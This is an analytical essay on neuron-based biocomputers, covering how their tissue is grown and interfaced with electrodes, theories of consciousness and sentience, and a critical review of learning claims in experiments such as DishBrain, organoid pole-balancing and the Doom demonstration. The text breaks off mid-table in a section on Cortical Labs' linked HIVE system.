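# Assessing Neuron-Based Computers for Consciousness, and Rules for Commercial Biocomputing

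## What neuron-based computers are and why their consciousness is in question

A neuron-based computer, or biocomputer, is a machine in which living neurons, connected to electronics, do part of the processing. The neurons grow on a grid of tiny electrodes. Software sends them electrical pulses that represent an input, records the activity that follows, and turns it into an output, such as a move in a game. The two leading companies, according to Spichak's *Biocomputing* (2026), are Cortical Labs in Australia, which makes a self-contained machine called the CL1, and FinalSpark in Switzerland, which lets researchers run experiments on its cells over the internet.

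The tasks are still small. *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* (McRae, October 2026) described millimetre-wide balls of human brain tissue whose combined signals identified Braille characters with up to 83% accuracy. A week later, *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) reported that Cortical Labs had linked 15 CL1s into one system. Part of the appeal is energy, since a human brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, but the savings are mostly hypothetical so far. The typical CL1 draws about 23 watts, slightly more than a whole brain, to support a tiny fraction of a brain's neurons.

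### Growing the cells

Early experiments used neurons from rodent embryos, so every new batch required killing animals. Most current work starts with blood or skin cells from a human volunteer. Laboratory staff treat these cells with chemical factors that return them to a pluripotent state, in which they can develop into almost any other cell type. These induced pluripotent stem cells multiply readily, so a few donors can supply many machines.

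*Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro* (Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main ways to turn stem cells into neurons. The slower method imitates embryonic development. Staff add molecules at set times to block or activate the signals that guide development, and the cells become neural stem cells and then neurons, whose type depends on the timing and the dose. The faster method switches on particular genes that turn stem cells almost directly into neurons. It produces purer cell populations, which is not always an advantage because some patterns of activity arise only when several cell types interact.

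In *Embodied Neurocomputation* (2026), a study by Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues grew two kinds of neurons, from the cortex and from the hippocampus (a region important for memory). They froze the cells after 30 to 40 days, thawed them, and placed 100,000 of each kind on a chip, in some cases over a bed of supporting cells called astrocytes. They then waited another 60 days for the network to mature. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or 430,000 times as many as the 200,000 placed on the chip.

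Those cells formed a neuron culture, meaning a flat layer. The alternative is a neural organoid, a small ball of neural tissue that models part of a brain. The methods for growing the two differ mainly at an early step. To make an organoid, staff gently spin the cells together and keep them in plates they cannot stick to, so that the cells assemble themselves into a ball. An organoid does not necessarily contain more cells than a flat culture. *Organoid intelligence (OI)* (2023), the paper that gave organoid computing its name, describes standard organoids as less than half a millimetre across with fewer than 100,000 cells, although other groups have grown them to 3 to 5 millimetres.

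An organoid adds structure. Its cells pack about as densely as in a brain, they can form layers, and in some organoids about 40% of the nerve fibres have myelin, the insulating sheath that speeds up signals. But the tissue in today's machines is immature and lacks the architecture of an adult brain. It resembles fetal tissue, as Agarwal notes in *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* (2025). The two labels also hide a lot of variation. In *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues (2023) argue that cultures lie on a continuum from simple layers to elaborate assemblies, and that ethical debate has focused on the word "organoid" and ignored differences in size, cell types and complexity. That seems right, so anyone judging one of these machines needs to know what tissue is on the chip, whatever the maker calls it.

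All of this tissue needs warmth, nutrients, gas exchange and waste removal to stay alive, and its lifespan is limited. Cortical Labs advertises a life of up to six months inside the CL1, while *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual lifespan of such cultures at a couple of months.

### Reading and writing with electrodes

A neuron signals by firing an action potential, or spike, an electrical event that lasts about a millisecond. A nearby electrode picks up the change in voltage. *CL API* (Hogan, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) explains that the CL1's electronics sample the electrodes 25,000 times a second, and a detection program logs the time of each spike and the electrode that registered it, but not which neuron fired. Zhou and colleagues' chip has 60 electrodes for its 200,000 cells, or more than 3,000 neurons per electrode, so its recordings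 are closer to the combined activity of many neurons than to a set of signals from individual ones.

The same kind of electrode that records from the cells can also stimulate them. A program chooses which electrodes to use and the strength and duration of the current. For instance, it might send 2 microamps for 200 microseconds with negative polarity, then the same with positive polarity. The second half balances the first, because leftover charge can damage the electrode. Such pulses make nearby neurons more likely to fire. One pulse carries little information, so encoding schemes rely on which electrodes send pulses and how often.

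Organoids are harder to connect to electrodes because a flat array touches only the cells at the surface. In FinalSpark's system, each organoid has just eight electrodes. The company's customers can also expose the tissue to dopamine and serotonin, two chemical messengers in the brain.

### One turn of a closed loop

The simplest way to use such a culture is open-loop, which means stimulating it and recording the response without sending anything back. In reservoir computing, which works this way, the untrained living network transforms the input, and a separate readout program is trained to interpret the result. Kagan and colleagues point out in their 2025 review that the neurons in such a set-up never learn to associate an input with a desired response, because all the learning happens in the external program.

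In a closed loop, the neurons' activity changes a task, and the result comes back to them as further stimulation. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, DishBrain, which connected human and mouse neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Zhou and colleagues' experiment on the CL1 also uses a closed loop and is easier to follow.

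The task takes place in a simulated room, a grid of six squares by six, where an agent has to find food by its smell. At each step the simulation works out where the odour is strongest and reduces the answer to a single number, $x$: −1 if it is to the left, 0 if it is straight ahead, and +1 if it is to the right or behind. The encoder, the software that turns the task into stimulation, converts that number into a pulse frequency:

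$$F(x) = F_{\min} + (F_{\max} - F_{\min})\,\frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

With a range of 4 to 40 pulses a second, "left" becomes 4, "ahead" becomes 22 and "right or behind" becomes 40. In the improved layout, a group of electrodes in the middle of the chip delivers these pulses together.

While the pulses arrive, the CL1 counts spikes in three other regions of the chip, which the experimenters have assigned to the actions "turn left", "move forward" and "turn right". The decoder, the software that turns neural activity into actions, compares each count with that region's recent spontaneous activity. It picks the region with the largest relative response, and the agent makes that region's move.

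The simulation then scores the move. Reaching the food scores +2, hitting a wall scores −0.2, and any other move scores the change in the strength of the smell. As feedback, the electrodes deliver five orderly bursts of pulses after a positive score and pulses at random after a zero or negative one. Next, the simulation measures the smell again and the cycle repeats. With the settings that worked best, the input lasts 2 to 4 seconds and the feedback twice as long, so one step takes 6 to 12 seconds.

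DishBrain's use of random pulses as a correction came from the free energy principle, a theory that neural systems tend to reduce the unpredictability of their input. If that holds for cells in a dish, noise after a bad move should push the network away from the activity that led to it. The experimenters call the score a "reward", but it is a number in a simulation, and nothing about the set-up implies that the orderly bursts feel pleasant or the random ones unpleasant.

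### Consciousness, sentience and valence

The question is whether neuron-based computers could be phenomenally conscious, meaning that they have experiences. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Presumably there is something it is like to be a bat but not a toaster. Consciousness in this sense is different from intelligence and from the ability to react to the environment, which a thermostat has.

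Sentience is the capacity for experiences with valence, the quality of feeling pleasant or unpleasant. According to a blog post, SelfAwarePatterns' *The semantic indeterminacy of sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch settles on this definition after considering drugs that might act separately on the two usual dimensions of emotion, valence and arousal (how intense or activating the emotion is). He concludes that valence is the one that matters for sentience. On this definition, a system could be conscious without being sentient if it had experiences but none of them felt good or bad.

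The distinction matters because many philosophers tie moral status to sentience. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Birch argues that any being deserves moral concern if it can feel pain, pleasure or anything else that is good or bad for it, even if it lacks language or rationality. He cites Jeremy Bentham's remark that the question about animals is whether they can suffer. The people who run a neuron culture that could suffer would therefore owe it moral concern, even if it was bad at finding simulated food.

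Other writers use the same words differently, which has caused confusion in this field. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* describes uses of "sentience" that range from the ability to have good and bad experiences to any response to a stimulus, which would make plants sentient. The DishBrain paper has "sentience" in its title but defines it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Cells can meet that definition without feeling anything. *Organoid intelligence* warns that words such as "sentience" and "consciousness" do not carry over directly to simple cell cultures. In the press, Agarwal's article mentions "living tissue that can feel pain" but describes no experiment that found pain in any organoid.

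Since a culture cannot report its experiences, researchers have to look for indirect evidence. One way to organise it, borrowed from work on AI, is to use indicators, which are properties whose presence or absence should change how likely we think it is that a system is conscious. *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious* (Simon and Long, 2023) describes the method, in which researchers take the leading scientific theories of consciousness, find the properties that are important in each, and check whether a given system has them. For example, some theories emphasise a mechanism that selects a little information and distributes it widely through the brain, so such a mechanism is an indicator. Finding one does not by itself prove that a system is conscious. In the method as presented in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), indicators inform credences, meaning degrees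 of belief stated as probabilities.

### The puzzle

Neurons are the only material known to support consciousness. Every creature whose consciousness is beyond serious dispute has a nervous system built from them, and the cells in a CL1 are human neurons. But these machines have very modest abilities. Zhou and colleagues' cultures received one of three possible signals and produced one of three possible moves. Digital AI systems can do far more, including holding conversations and writing software, and most researchers do not consider them conscious. Opinion on that is far from settled. *AI and Consciousness* cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued in 2023 for about a 25% credence in conscious AI within a decade, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious.

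Theories of consciousness disagree about whether a system's material or its performance should count for more. Computational functionalism holds that running the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, whatever the material. On that view, the neuron culture's computations matter, and being alive does not itself count in its favor. The biological substrate view holds that consciousness requires properties of living matter. *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, discusses a version called biological naturalism, on which a living substrate is necessary. That would rule out present digital AI however well it performed, but it would not rule out the neuron culture.

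Even if consciousness requires living tissue, being alive is not enough, since the neurons in a person under deep anaesthesia are alive too. Whether a biocomputer could be conscious depends on which feature of living tissue matters, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes several proposals. On one, every cell already has a basic sentience of its own, so a skin sample would raise the same question as a biocomputer. John Searle compared consciousness to digestion, a higher-level feature that a particular organ produces through particular processes. On that view, a scrap of brain tissue may not do what a brain does. A newer proposal by Milinkovic and Aru is based on the way living tissue computes, which does not separate neatly into levels as a digital program does and is closely tied to the tissue's energy supply. A neuron culture might well compute in this way, but it is unclear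 whether it has enough organisation for that to matter.

In *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* (2024), Birch holds that scepticism is appropriate for current organoids, but that it would be unwise to dismiss the possibility that organoids could develop sentience.

Going further requires assessing particular machines, and the order of the steps matters. The assessor must first establish that the cells learned something, because several indicators concern learning and a clever readout program can produce the same performance even if the cells learned nothing. The assessor then decides whether to judge the cells alone or together with the encoder, the decoder and the simulated room, since the whole system may have a property that the living part lacks. The next step is to choose a framework, which for living cells has to cover more than the computational properties that matter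 for digital AI, and score the machine against it. Finally, the assessor weighs the scores by how plausible the underlying theories are and decides what precautions the resulting credence justifies.

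## Checking what the neurons have learned

A culture's score in a game can rise even if its cells have learned nothing. The recording electrodes may pick up stray current, the cells' activity may drift in a way that happens to raise the score, or the software may be what improved. Zhou and colleagues define "learning" as changes in the living network that improve its performance on a task. To demonstrate learning in this sense, an experiment has to show that performance improved, that changes in the cells caused the improvement, and that the feedback caused those changes.

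Without the link to feedback, the cells might only have adapted. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptivity as a system's spontaneous adjustment to changing input, and learning as change directed at a goal or reward. Stimulation can change living neurons without bringing them closer to a goal, so the best evidence of learning comes from closed-loop experiments. The open-loop Braille reader provides no evidence of learning, and *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* says the experiment was not a direct test of it.

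Researchers built closed loops with cultured neurons before companies began selling them. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* traces these systems to Steve Potter's group, which connected a culture to a simulated animal, and to later work in which a culture controlled the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft. In their 2023 review, Kagan and colleagues argued that the early attempts at goal-directed behaviour were not robust or detailed enough to establish learning, and they presented their own experiment as the first success.

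### DishBrain and Pong

For DishBrain, Kagan and colleagues put roughly a million cortical neurons on each chip, taken from mouse embryos or grown from human stem cells. Eight electrodes signalled where the ball was relative to the paddle, and their pulses sped up from 4 to 40 a second as the ball approached. The software compared the activity of two sets of recording regions and moved the paddle up or down accordingly. After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together for a tenth of a second. After a miss, they delivered random pulses for four seconds, and then the ball restarted in a random direction.

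The main experiment compared the first 5 minutes of each 20-minute session with the last 15. Rallies got longer for the mouse cells (101 sessions with 9 cultures) and the human cells (138 sessions with 11 cultures). They did not get longer for the controls, which were chips with no cells, living cultures that received no information about the ball, and a simulated player driven by random noise. They also did not get longer for kidney cells, which don't fire.

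The test statistics for the improvement were $t = 6.15$ for mouse cells and $t = 10.44$ for human cells. Dividing each by the square root of the number of sessions gives substantial effect sizes of roughly 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations. But sessions with the same culture are not independent, so the real sample is closer to 20 cultures than to 239 sessions. The human cells also started out worse than most of the controls, so part of their gain was catching up. In the last 15 minutes, both kinds of culture beat every control on rally length. Other measures were less clear. For example, the mouse cultures missed the opening ball about as often as the chips with no cells did.

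In a pilot study, the empty chips also seemed to play the game, and the team suspected that the software was counting its own pulses as spikes. The first fix was unreliable. The second was to ignore all activity in the paddle-controlling regions whenever the system sent a pulse.

A follow-up experiment with 486 sessions varied the feedback. Some cultures got the usual signals. For others, stimulation stopped after a miss and the ball then restarted in a random direction. In the third condition, the ball kept bouncing after a miss and the cultures got no feedback. Only the cultures with the usual signals improved over time, although pausing stimulation after a miss also led to better play than no feedback.

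The consequences of a miss therefore made a difference. But the study had no condition in which cultures received the same pulses at times unrelated to their play, so the pulses might have changed the cultures in a helpful way regardless of what the cells did. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the stimulation differed between conditions and suggest decoupling it from the game in future work. They also did not randomise the experiments or blind the experimenters, though they hid the conditions where possible before the final analysis.

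The cultures' performance improved within sessions, but the team found no robust improvement from one session to the next. The cultures seemed to relearn the task each time.

### Why random pulses might teach

The neuroscientist Karl Friston, one of DishBrain's authors, developed the free energy principle, the theory behind this feedback. It treats a self-organising system as having an implicit model of what causes its inputs. Let $o$ be an input, $s$ its hidden causes, and $q(s)$ the system's current estimate of those causes. The variational free energy is

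$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big] - \ln p(o)$$

The last term, $-\ln p(o)$, is called surprise and is large when the model gives the input a low probability. The first term measures how far the estimate is from the best one available. It can't be negative, so the free energy $F$ is never smaller than surprise. According to the theory, systems tend to reduce $F$, either by improving their estimates or by acting so that their inputs become easier to predict.

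In Pong, the input stays predictable only when the network hits the ball, so a network that reduces its free energy should hit the ball more often over time.

Kagan and colleagues tested this by measuring the entropy of the cells' firing, which is a rough stand-in for average surprise. If $p$ is the probability of a spike in a tenth of a second, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

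As predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest, and it rose after random feedback. But it rose even higher after silent feedback, although the cultures learned less from it. Kagan and colleagues call the results supportive but not conclusive.

They also mention a more ordinary explanation: rapid regular pulses stabilise connections between neurons, and random pulses disrupt them. It's hard to separate the two explanations with this experiment, because the signals differed in more than predictability. The random signal had twice the voltage of the regular one and lasted 40 times as long. DishBrain may have learned even if the free energy principle isn't the correct explanation.

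### The dispute over "sentience"

The paper's definition of sentience as responsiveness comes from the same body of theory. Thirty researchers objected in a letter to the journal, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), which contrasted the favourable media coverage with a widespread negative reaction among scientists.

*Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, the reply by Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), lists charges that the DishBrain team oversold its work to create media buzz, used unsupported terms, and left out earlier research. It says the team chose "sentience" to be deflationary. In writing on the free energy principle, many familiar words have narrow technical meanings. For example, "surprise" is a measure of information and a "belief" is a probability distribution. The team had added a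 definition of sentience after comments on an early draft. The reply concedes that the introduction lacked the citations that Balci and colleagues had identified, and proposes that future papers include glossaries.

Many people see a paper's title but never its definitions, so a technical redefinition that would cause no trouble in many fields can cause confusion here. The reply is therefore a better defense against the charge of bad faith than against the charge of causing confusion. The word "sentience" also adds nothing to an assessment of consciousness, because none of DishBrain's measurements could distinguish a system that only responds from one that has experiences.

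A blog post by The NESS (2022) went further, arguing that even "Pong" was a metaphor, because the cells only received pulses and fired, and a computer could have drawn the same data as many other games. A neuroscientist quoted by the Science Media Centre described the results as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". Both points seem right, but neither counts against learning, because feedback can change how the cells respond without their knowing about a game.

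### Twelve settings out of 1,296

Zhou and colleagues' experiment, in which cultures steer a simulated agent towards food, raises a different problem. The team screened 1,296 combinations of the encoder's six settings, such as the strength and maximum frequency of the pulses, and twelve consistently beat the baselines. The project took about 4,000 hours and 26 cultures.

Testing that many combinations makes some lucky results almost certain. In the first stage, a top result had to reach the 99th percentile of scores from simulated random spikes. If no combination had any effect, about 1% of the 1,296, or 13, would still pass by luck, so twelve top results from a single screen would be very weak evidence of a real effect.

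To guard against this, the team ran each combination on several cultures at once and used their combined score. It then took a shortlist of 64 combinations to a second stage, with different cultures, a different mix of cells and an improved electrode layout, and tested each one four times. A combination that did well in the first stage only by luck would be no more likely than any other to get lucky again, and if the same 1% bar applied, fewer than one of the 64 would pass by chance on average. This retest is the study's best evidence that some settings work better than others.

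How much the cultures learned is less clear. In one version of the second stage, they played five episodes of 30 steps, with two-minute rests in between. The team measured agreement, the share of steps on which the culture's move matched the direction of the smell. Random moves should match it about a third of the time.

| Results | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Episode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
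| Top 1% by score | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Top 5% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Top 10% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Bottom 1% | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Top 1%, shuffled decoder | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| No cells | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

In the top 1%, agreement rose from 0.39 to 0.53, but nearly all of the rise came in the last episode. The gain shrinks as the group widens, which could mean that the best settings are special or that the best results were partly lucky. Selection could even create the upward trend. If cultures drift at random, some towards better play and some towards worse, ranking them by total score would put the upward drifters at the top and the downward drifters at the bottom. Agreement in the bottom group did fall, which fits this explanation, but Zhou and colleagues interpret the fall as real adaptation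 that did not suit the task.

The chips with no cells show that stray current did not solve the task. The shuffled decoder, which reassigns the three recording regions to the wrong moves, is a weaker check than it appears, because its score follows from the true decoder's score. There are six ways to assign three regions to three moves. Whichever region is most active, exactly two of the six assignments map it to the correct move, so the six agreement rates must average one third. If the true assignment scores 0.528, the other five must average $(2 - 0.528)/5 = 0.294$, which is the published figure. The shuffled decoder would therefore score 0.294 even if the 0.528 were due to chance.

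One individual reassignment, which swapped left and right but kept "forward" the same, is more informative. Agreement still rose from 0.33 to 0.41, at about two-thirds of the original rate. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the cultures mainly learned when to move forward. A habit of moving forward could explain some of the rise. For example, if the food were straight ahead on 60% of steps and a culture moved forward 80% of the time whatever the signal, agreement would be about 0.52. But that habit wouldn't by itself explain why swapping left and right lowered the final figure from 0.53 to 0.41, unless the cultures also favoured one side. Counting the moves that followed each signal would help to show how much of the agreement came from habit.

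As with DishBrain, no living culture received feedback unrelated to its score. The most convincing next step would be to fix the 12 combinations in advance, run them on new cultures with both real feedback and unrelated feedback, and report every run.

### The comparison with DQN

Zhou and colleagues also report that the cultures outperformed a deep Q-network (DQN), a reinforcement-learning program that uses an artificial neural network to estimate the value of each action. The cultures scored 1.18 times as high as the DQN in a single run of 150 steps and 1.25 times as high over five episodes.

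The comparison favored the program in some respects. The team tried around 9,500 configurations of the program, far more than it tried for the cultures, and tuned them for the same short run. It also compared the same top percentage of results for the program and the cultures.

But DQN is a poor choice for a task with three signals and three moves. A table of nine numbers, one for each pairing of signal and move, could represent everything a player needs to learn. Zhou and colleagues left out table-based methods because they wanted a comparison with how a network learns. Their DQN also learned from each step only once, whereas the standard version stores its experiences and reuses them. With up to 200 times as many episodes, their DQN reached about 75% of the maximum score.

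The cultures may also have had more practice than the comparison implies. They rested for only two minutes between trials, and the team could not rule out effects carrying over from earlier ones. The result shows that selected cultures can improve within very few steps, but not that neurons learn this task faster than a well-chosen program would.

### Organoids that balance a pole

The strongest evidence on feedback comes from organoids. UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) describes a study in *Cell Reports* in which mouse organoids balanced a virtual pole hinged to a moving cart. *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, an earlier version of the study by Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, gives more detail.

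The team first stimulated individual neurons to see which others responded. It then chose two neurons to receive the angle of the pole, two whose firing pushed the cart, and 5 to 12 others for training. An attempt ended when the pole tilted more than 16 degrees. Training pulses came only between attempts, and only when the average of the last five attempts fell below the average of the last 20.

Robbins and colleagues compared three conditions in 15-minute cycles: no training pulses, pulses to randomly chosen neurons (random training), and pulses to pairs of neurons chosen by a reinforcement-learning program that favoured pairs associated with past improvement (adaptive training). To count as proficient, a cycle had to beat a threshold based on the top 1% of performances by a random software controller. In the earlier version of the paper, organoids did so in 2.3% of cycles with no training,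 4.4% with random training and 22.8% with adaptive training. UC Santa Cruz reports the published figures as 4.5% for random training and 46% for adaptive training, but doesn't explain why the adaptive figure doubled.

The random condition also stimulated living tissue after poor performance, so stimulation alone can't easily explain the result. The comparison is imperfect, though, because random training pulsed five neurons at a time and adaptive training pulsed only two. The team also chose new input and output neurons if an organoid never balanced the pole for more than 10 seconds in its first cycle.

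Part of the learning took place in the program, which identified the pulses that helped. But the program sent no training pulses while the organoid was balancing the pole, so the pulses must have changed the tissue in some way that lasted into the next attempt. After 45 minutes of rest, performance returned to its starting level.

ECOticias reports that the improvement disappeared when the researchers blocked AMPA and NMDA receptors, which neurons use to respond to the chemical messenger glutamate. This fits with learning, because NMDA receptors are important for strengthening connections between neurons. But AMPA receptors carry much of the brain's fast signalling, so blocking them could impair performance even on a task that required no learning.

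Other work has looked for such mechanisms without setting a task. In *Human neural organoid microphysiological systems show the building blocks* (2025), Alam El Din, Moenkemoeller and colleagues examined human organoids for synapses, for genes that switch on quickly after neural activity, and for short- and long-term changes in the strength of particular connections. Their results make learning in human organoids more plausible, but they don't show that an organoid has learned a task, because a connection can grow stronger without helping with any task.

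### A checklist for claims of learning

None of these experiments passes every check below. The pole-balancing study comes closest, and its results are evidence of short-lived learning that relied heavily on software.

- Run the task without active neurons. Empty chips and cells that don't fire can reveal electrical artefacts. This matters because, as Robbins and colleagues note, even an inanimate hydrogel has improved at Pong when connected to a similar loop.
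- Give some cultures feedback that has nothing to do with their performance. Ideally, each one receives a recording of another culture's feedback, so that the amount and pattern of stimulation are the same. If these cultures improve just as much, the feedback did not teach them anything.
- Test again after a rest. DishBrain's cultures seemed to start over in each session, and the organoids lost their gains within 45 minutes. Zhou and colleagues tested rests of only two minutes between episodes.
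- Block plasticity, preferably with a drug that leaves ordinary signalling intact. The cells should still respond to the input but stop improving.
- Repeat the experiment in another laboratory, with the settings fixed in advance and every run reported. DishBrain and the CL1 study both come from Cortical Labs, as does a follow-up by Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*.
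- Look for simpler changes that could raise the score. Nadimi, Gogineni and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids*, stimulated two organoids on five days over a week and a third only on the last day. By then, about 10% of the electrodes over the first two registered a response, compared with about 93% for the third. Three organoids are too few for firm conclusions, but the difference is large. If responses weaken more in one part of a culture than in another, the decoder will start to choose different moves, and some of those changes will happen to help. *Assembloid learning* counts habituation, in which a system stops responding to a harmless stimulus, as a simple form of learning. It is still much less than learning to find food or balance a pole.

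## Separating the cells from the software

The program that trained the pole-balancing organoids kept a running record of which pulses had helped. If an assessor counts that program as part of the machine, the machine has a lasting memory of its training. The tissue alone retained its training for less than 45 minutes. The same experiment therefore supports two different scores, and an assessment means little unless the assessor specifies which parts of the system it covers.

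An assessor could judge the tissue alone, the tissue with its software, or a whole group of linked machines. Engineers tend to include more than the tissue. Schottlender and colleagues, for example, define their field as the study of living neural networks joined to hardware and software in a closed loop. That definition suits a study of performance, but theories of consciousness differ on what to assess. The biological substrate view supports judging the tissue alone. Under computational functionalism, the wider systems remain candidates, because the software may run part of the relevant computation.

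### Reservoir computing

Open-loop machines are the easiest place to separate the two contributions, because the design already separates them. Let $u_t$ be the input at time $t$ and $r_t$ the state of the living network, the reservoir. Then

$$r_t = f(r_{t-1}, u_t), \qquad y_t = W r_t$$

The function $f$ is whatever the tissue does, and $y_t$ is the machine's output. Training adjusts only the weights $W$, which are part of the readout program. The reservoir helps if it responds differently enough to similar inputs that a simple readout can distinguish them. It also holds a brief trace of earlier inputs, because $r_t$ depends on $r_{t-1}$.

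Many physical systems can serve as the reservoir in a reservoir computer. In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka used ripples in a bucket of water as a reservoir to tell apart recordings of the words "zero" and "one". Good performance by a reservoir computer is therefore weak evidence of anything mental in the reservoir.

The best-known living example is Brainoware, presented by Cai and colleagues in 2023. They used a brain organoid as the reservoir for two tasks, recognising Japanese vowels and predicting a chaotic series of numbers. For the vowels, features of the sound determined which electrodes sent pulses and how strong the pulses were. For the numbers, the pulses came at fixed intervals and only their strength varied. In both tasks, only the readout program was given the correct answers, and it learned to match the organoid's responses to them. The organoid may also have adapted,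 since Cai and colleagues describe unsupervised learning, in which stimulation reshaped its connections without any signal about which answers were right.

*Brain Organoid Computing* (Talavera and Ulmann, 2025) cites Brainoware as evidence that organoids learn quickly. On the prediction task, Brainoware needed 4 passes through the training data to nearly match the performance of a conventional neural network that needed 50. But the conventional network had to learn all its internal weights, while Brainoware's training only had to fit a readout. Reservoirs made of any material have this advantage, so a software reservoir would be a better comparison.

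### What the Braille organoids added

The University of Bristol's Braille reader makes the tissue's contribution easier to measure. A robot arm slid a touch sensor over 26 raised letters, ten times at each of five depths, to produce 1,300 recordings. Software divided the sensor into eight regions, one per electrode, and converted the activity in each region into the number, strength, length and timing of pulses. The organoid's spike counts over the next half-second went to a support vector machine (SVM), a standard program that learns to sort data into categories.

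With one organoid, the SVM identified 61% of letters on average, compared with about 4% for guessing. With the spike counts from three organoids, it identified 83%. Each organoid sat on its own electrodes, and the SVM combined their counts.

*Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* also reports that the same SVM scored 82% when trained directly on the pulses, with no organoid involved. The encoder had evidently already put most of the useful information into the pulses. A single organoid lost some of that information, but three organoids that responded differently together kept enough to bring the score back up.

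The team's evidence that the tissue helps comes from a noise test. When the team corrupted half the channels, the SVM that read the pulses fell to between 55% and 67%, depending on the type of noise, while the SVM that read three organoids scored between 68% and 83%. But the team added the noise to the recorded spike counts, after the organoids had responded, so the tissue never received noisy input. Redundancy probably protected the score, since the SVM had three overlapping versions of each letter to work from. Three differently scrambled software copies of the pulses might have worked as well. Corrupting the touch data before it reaches the organoids would be a more informative test.

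An assessor who judges the tissue alone should credit it only with a repeatable response that depends on the input, because the encoder and the SVM could read Braille without the tissue.

### Who is playing Doom?

In February 2026 Cortical Labs posted a video of neurons on a CL1 playing the 1993 shooting game Doom. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) quotes the company's Alon Loeffler as saying that the 200,000 neurons play "a lot like a beginner". An independent researcher, Sean Cole, published the code, so anyone can see where the trained software is.

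Most of the software runs on a separate computer, which also runs the game. According to the project's documentation on Mintlify, an encoder network receives the player's health, ammunition and position, the positions of up to five enemies, and optionally the screen image. It then sets a pulse frequency and strength for each of eight electrodes. The CL1 delivers the pulses, counts the spikes in eight groups of electrodes and sends back eight numbers, by default ten times a second. A decoder network turns those numbers into one of 54 combinations of moves. A third network, used in training, estimates future reward. The cells also receive feedback pulses that depend on the reward.

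According to a comment in the code, the CL1 "performs NO computation". This refers to the trained models and the game, which run elsewhere. The neurons still turn pulses into spikes, and the important question is whether they do more than that.

Zhou and colleagues' navigation experiment used a fixed formula as its encoder, but the Doom encoder learns. It tries out pulses, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes it more likely to repeat the ones that led to reward. Suppose the cells never changed, and one pattern of pulses always produced the spikes for "turn left" and another the spikes for "attack". The encoder could still learn to send the right pattern at the right moment, in which case it would be playing the game and the neurons would only be relaying its choices.

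Cole's main reply to doubts about the cells' role is an ablation test, which removes or replaces one component to see what the system loses. His code can replace the spike counts with zeros or random numbers, and he reports in *doom-neuron* that both lead to "zero learning".

For the zeros, the mathematics guarantees this result. In the version shown in the video, the decoder multiplies the spike counts $s$ by a table of weights $W$ and adds nothing. The probability of choosing move $a$ is

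$$P(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}, \qquad z = W s$$

If $s$ is zero, every $z_a$ is zero and each of the 54 moves has a probability of 1/54 whatever the weights are, so the program can't learn anything useful. Random numbers contain no information about the game, so the decoder can at most learn to favour some moves in general. Both tests check whether the decoder needs its input, and a keyboard would pass them too because unplugging it would stop the game.

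An outside rerun by Buntz (2026), *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, makes the problem clearer because it used only the software, with no neurons. In 451 runs on one type of processor, the agent passed a modest score threshold in 27% of episodes with the "neuron signal" intact, 7% with noise and 8% with silence. It never killed an enemy in any condition, and the results depended heavily on the random starting values. Buntz concludes that the decoder does not simply ignore its input, but accepts that the test can't show that living cells are responsible for the performance. I would put it more strongly, because a system with no cells passed the test. The intact signal presumably came from the simulator in Cortical Labs' software kit, whose spikes Cole describes as random, so it isn't clear that the better score came from information about the game.

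The more relevant test is to stop the software from learning. Cole reports that the reward still improved after he froze the encoder, but he gives no figures and doesn't mention freezing the decoder, which can learn under the default settings. If the reward rose with both frozen, and rose more with real feedback than with unrelated feedback, the improvement would have come from the cells. Until someone publishes that result, the Doom demonstration shows that neurons can be part of a game-playing loop, but not whether they learned any of the game.

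### HIVE: one system or fifteen?

Cortical Labs presented HIVE, its group of 15 linked CL1s, at a conference in Washington in October 2026. Edwards (2026), in *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers*, gives the company's preliminary results for a task in which a character crosses a grid to reach a target. As a share of the maximum score, they were:

| System | Score |
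|---|---|
| DQN, the reinforcement-learning program | about 32% |
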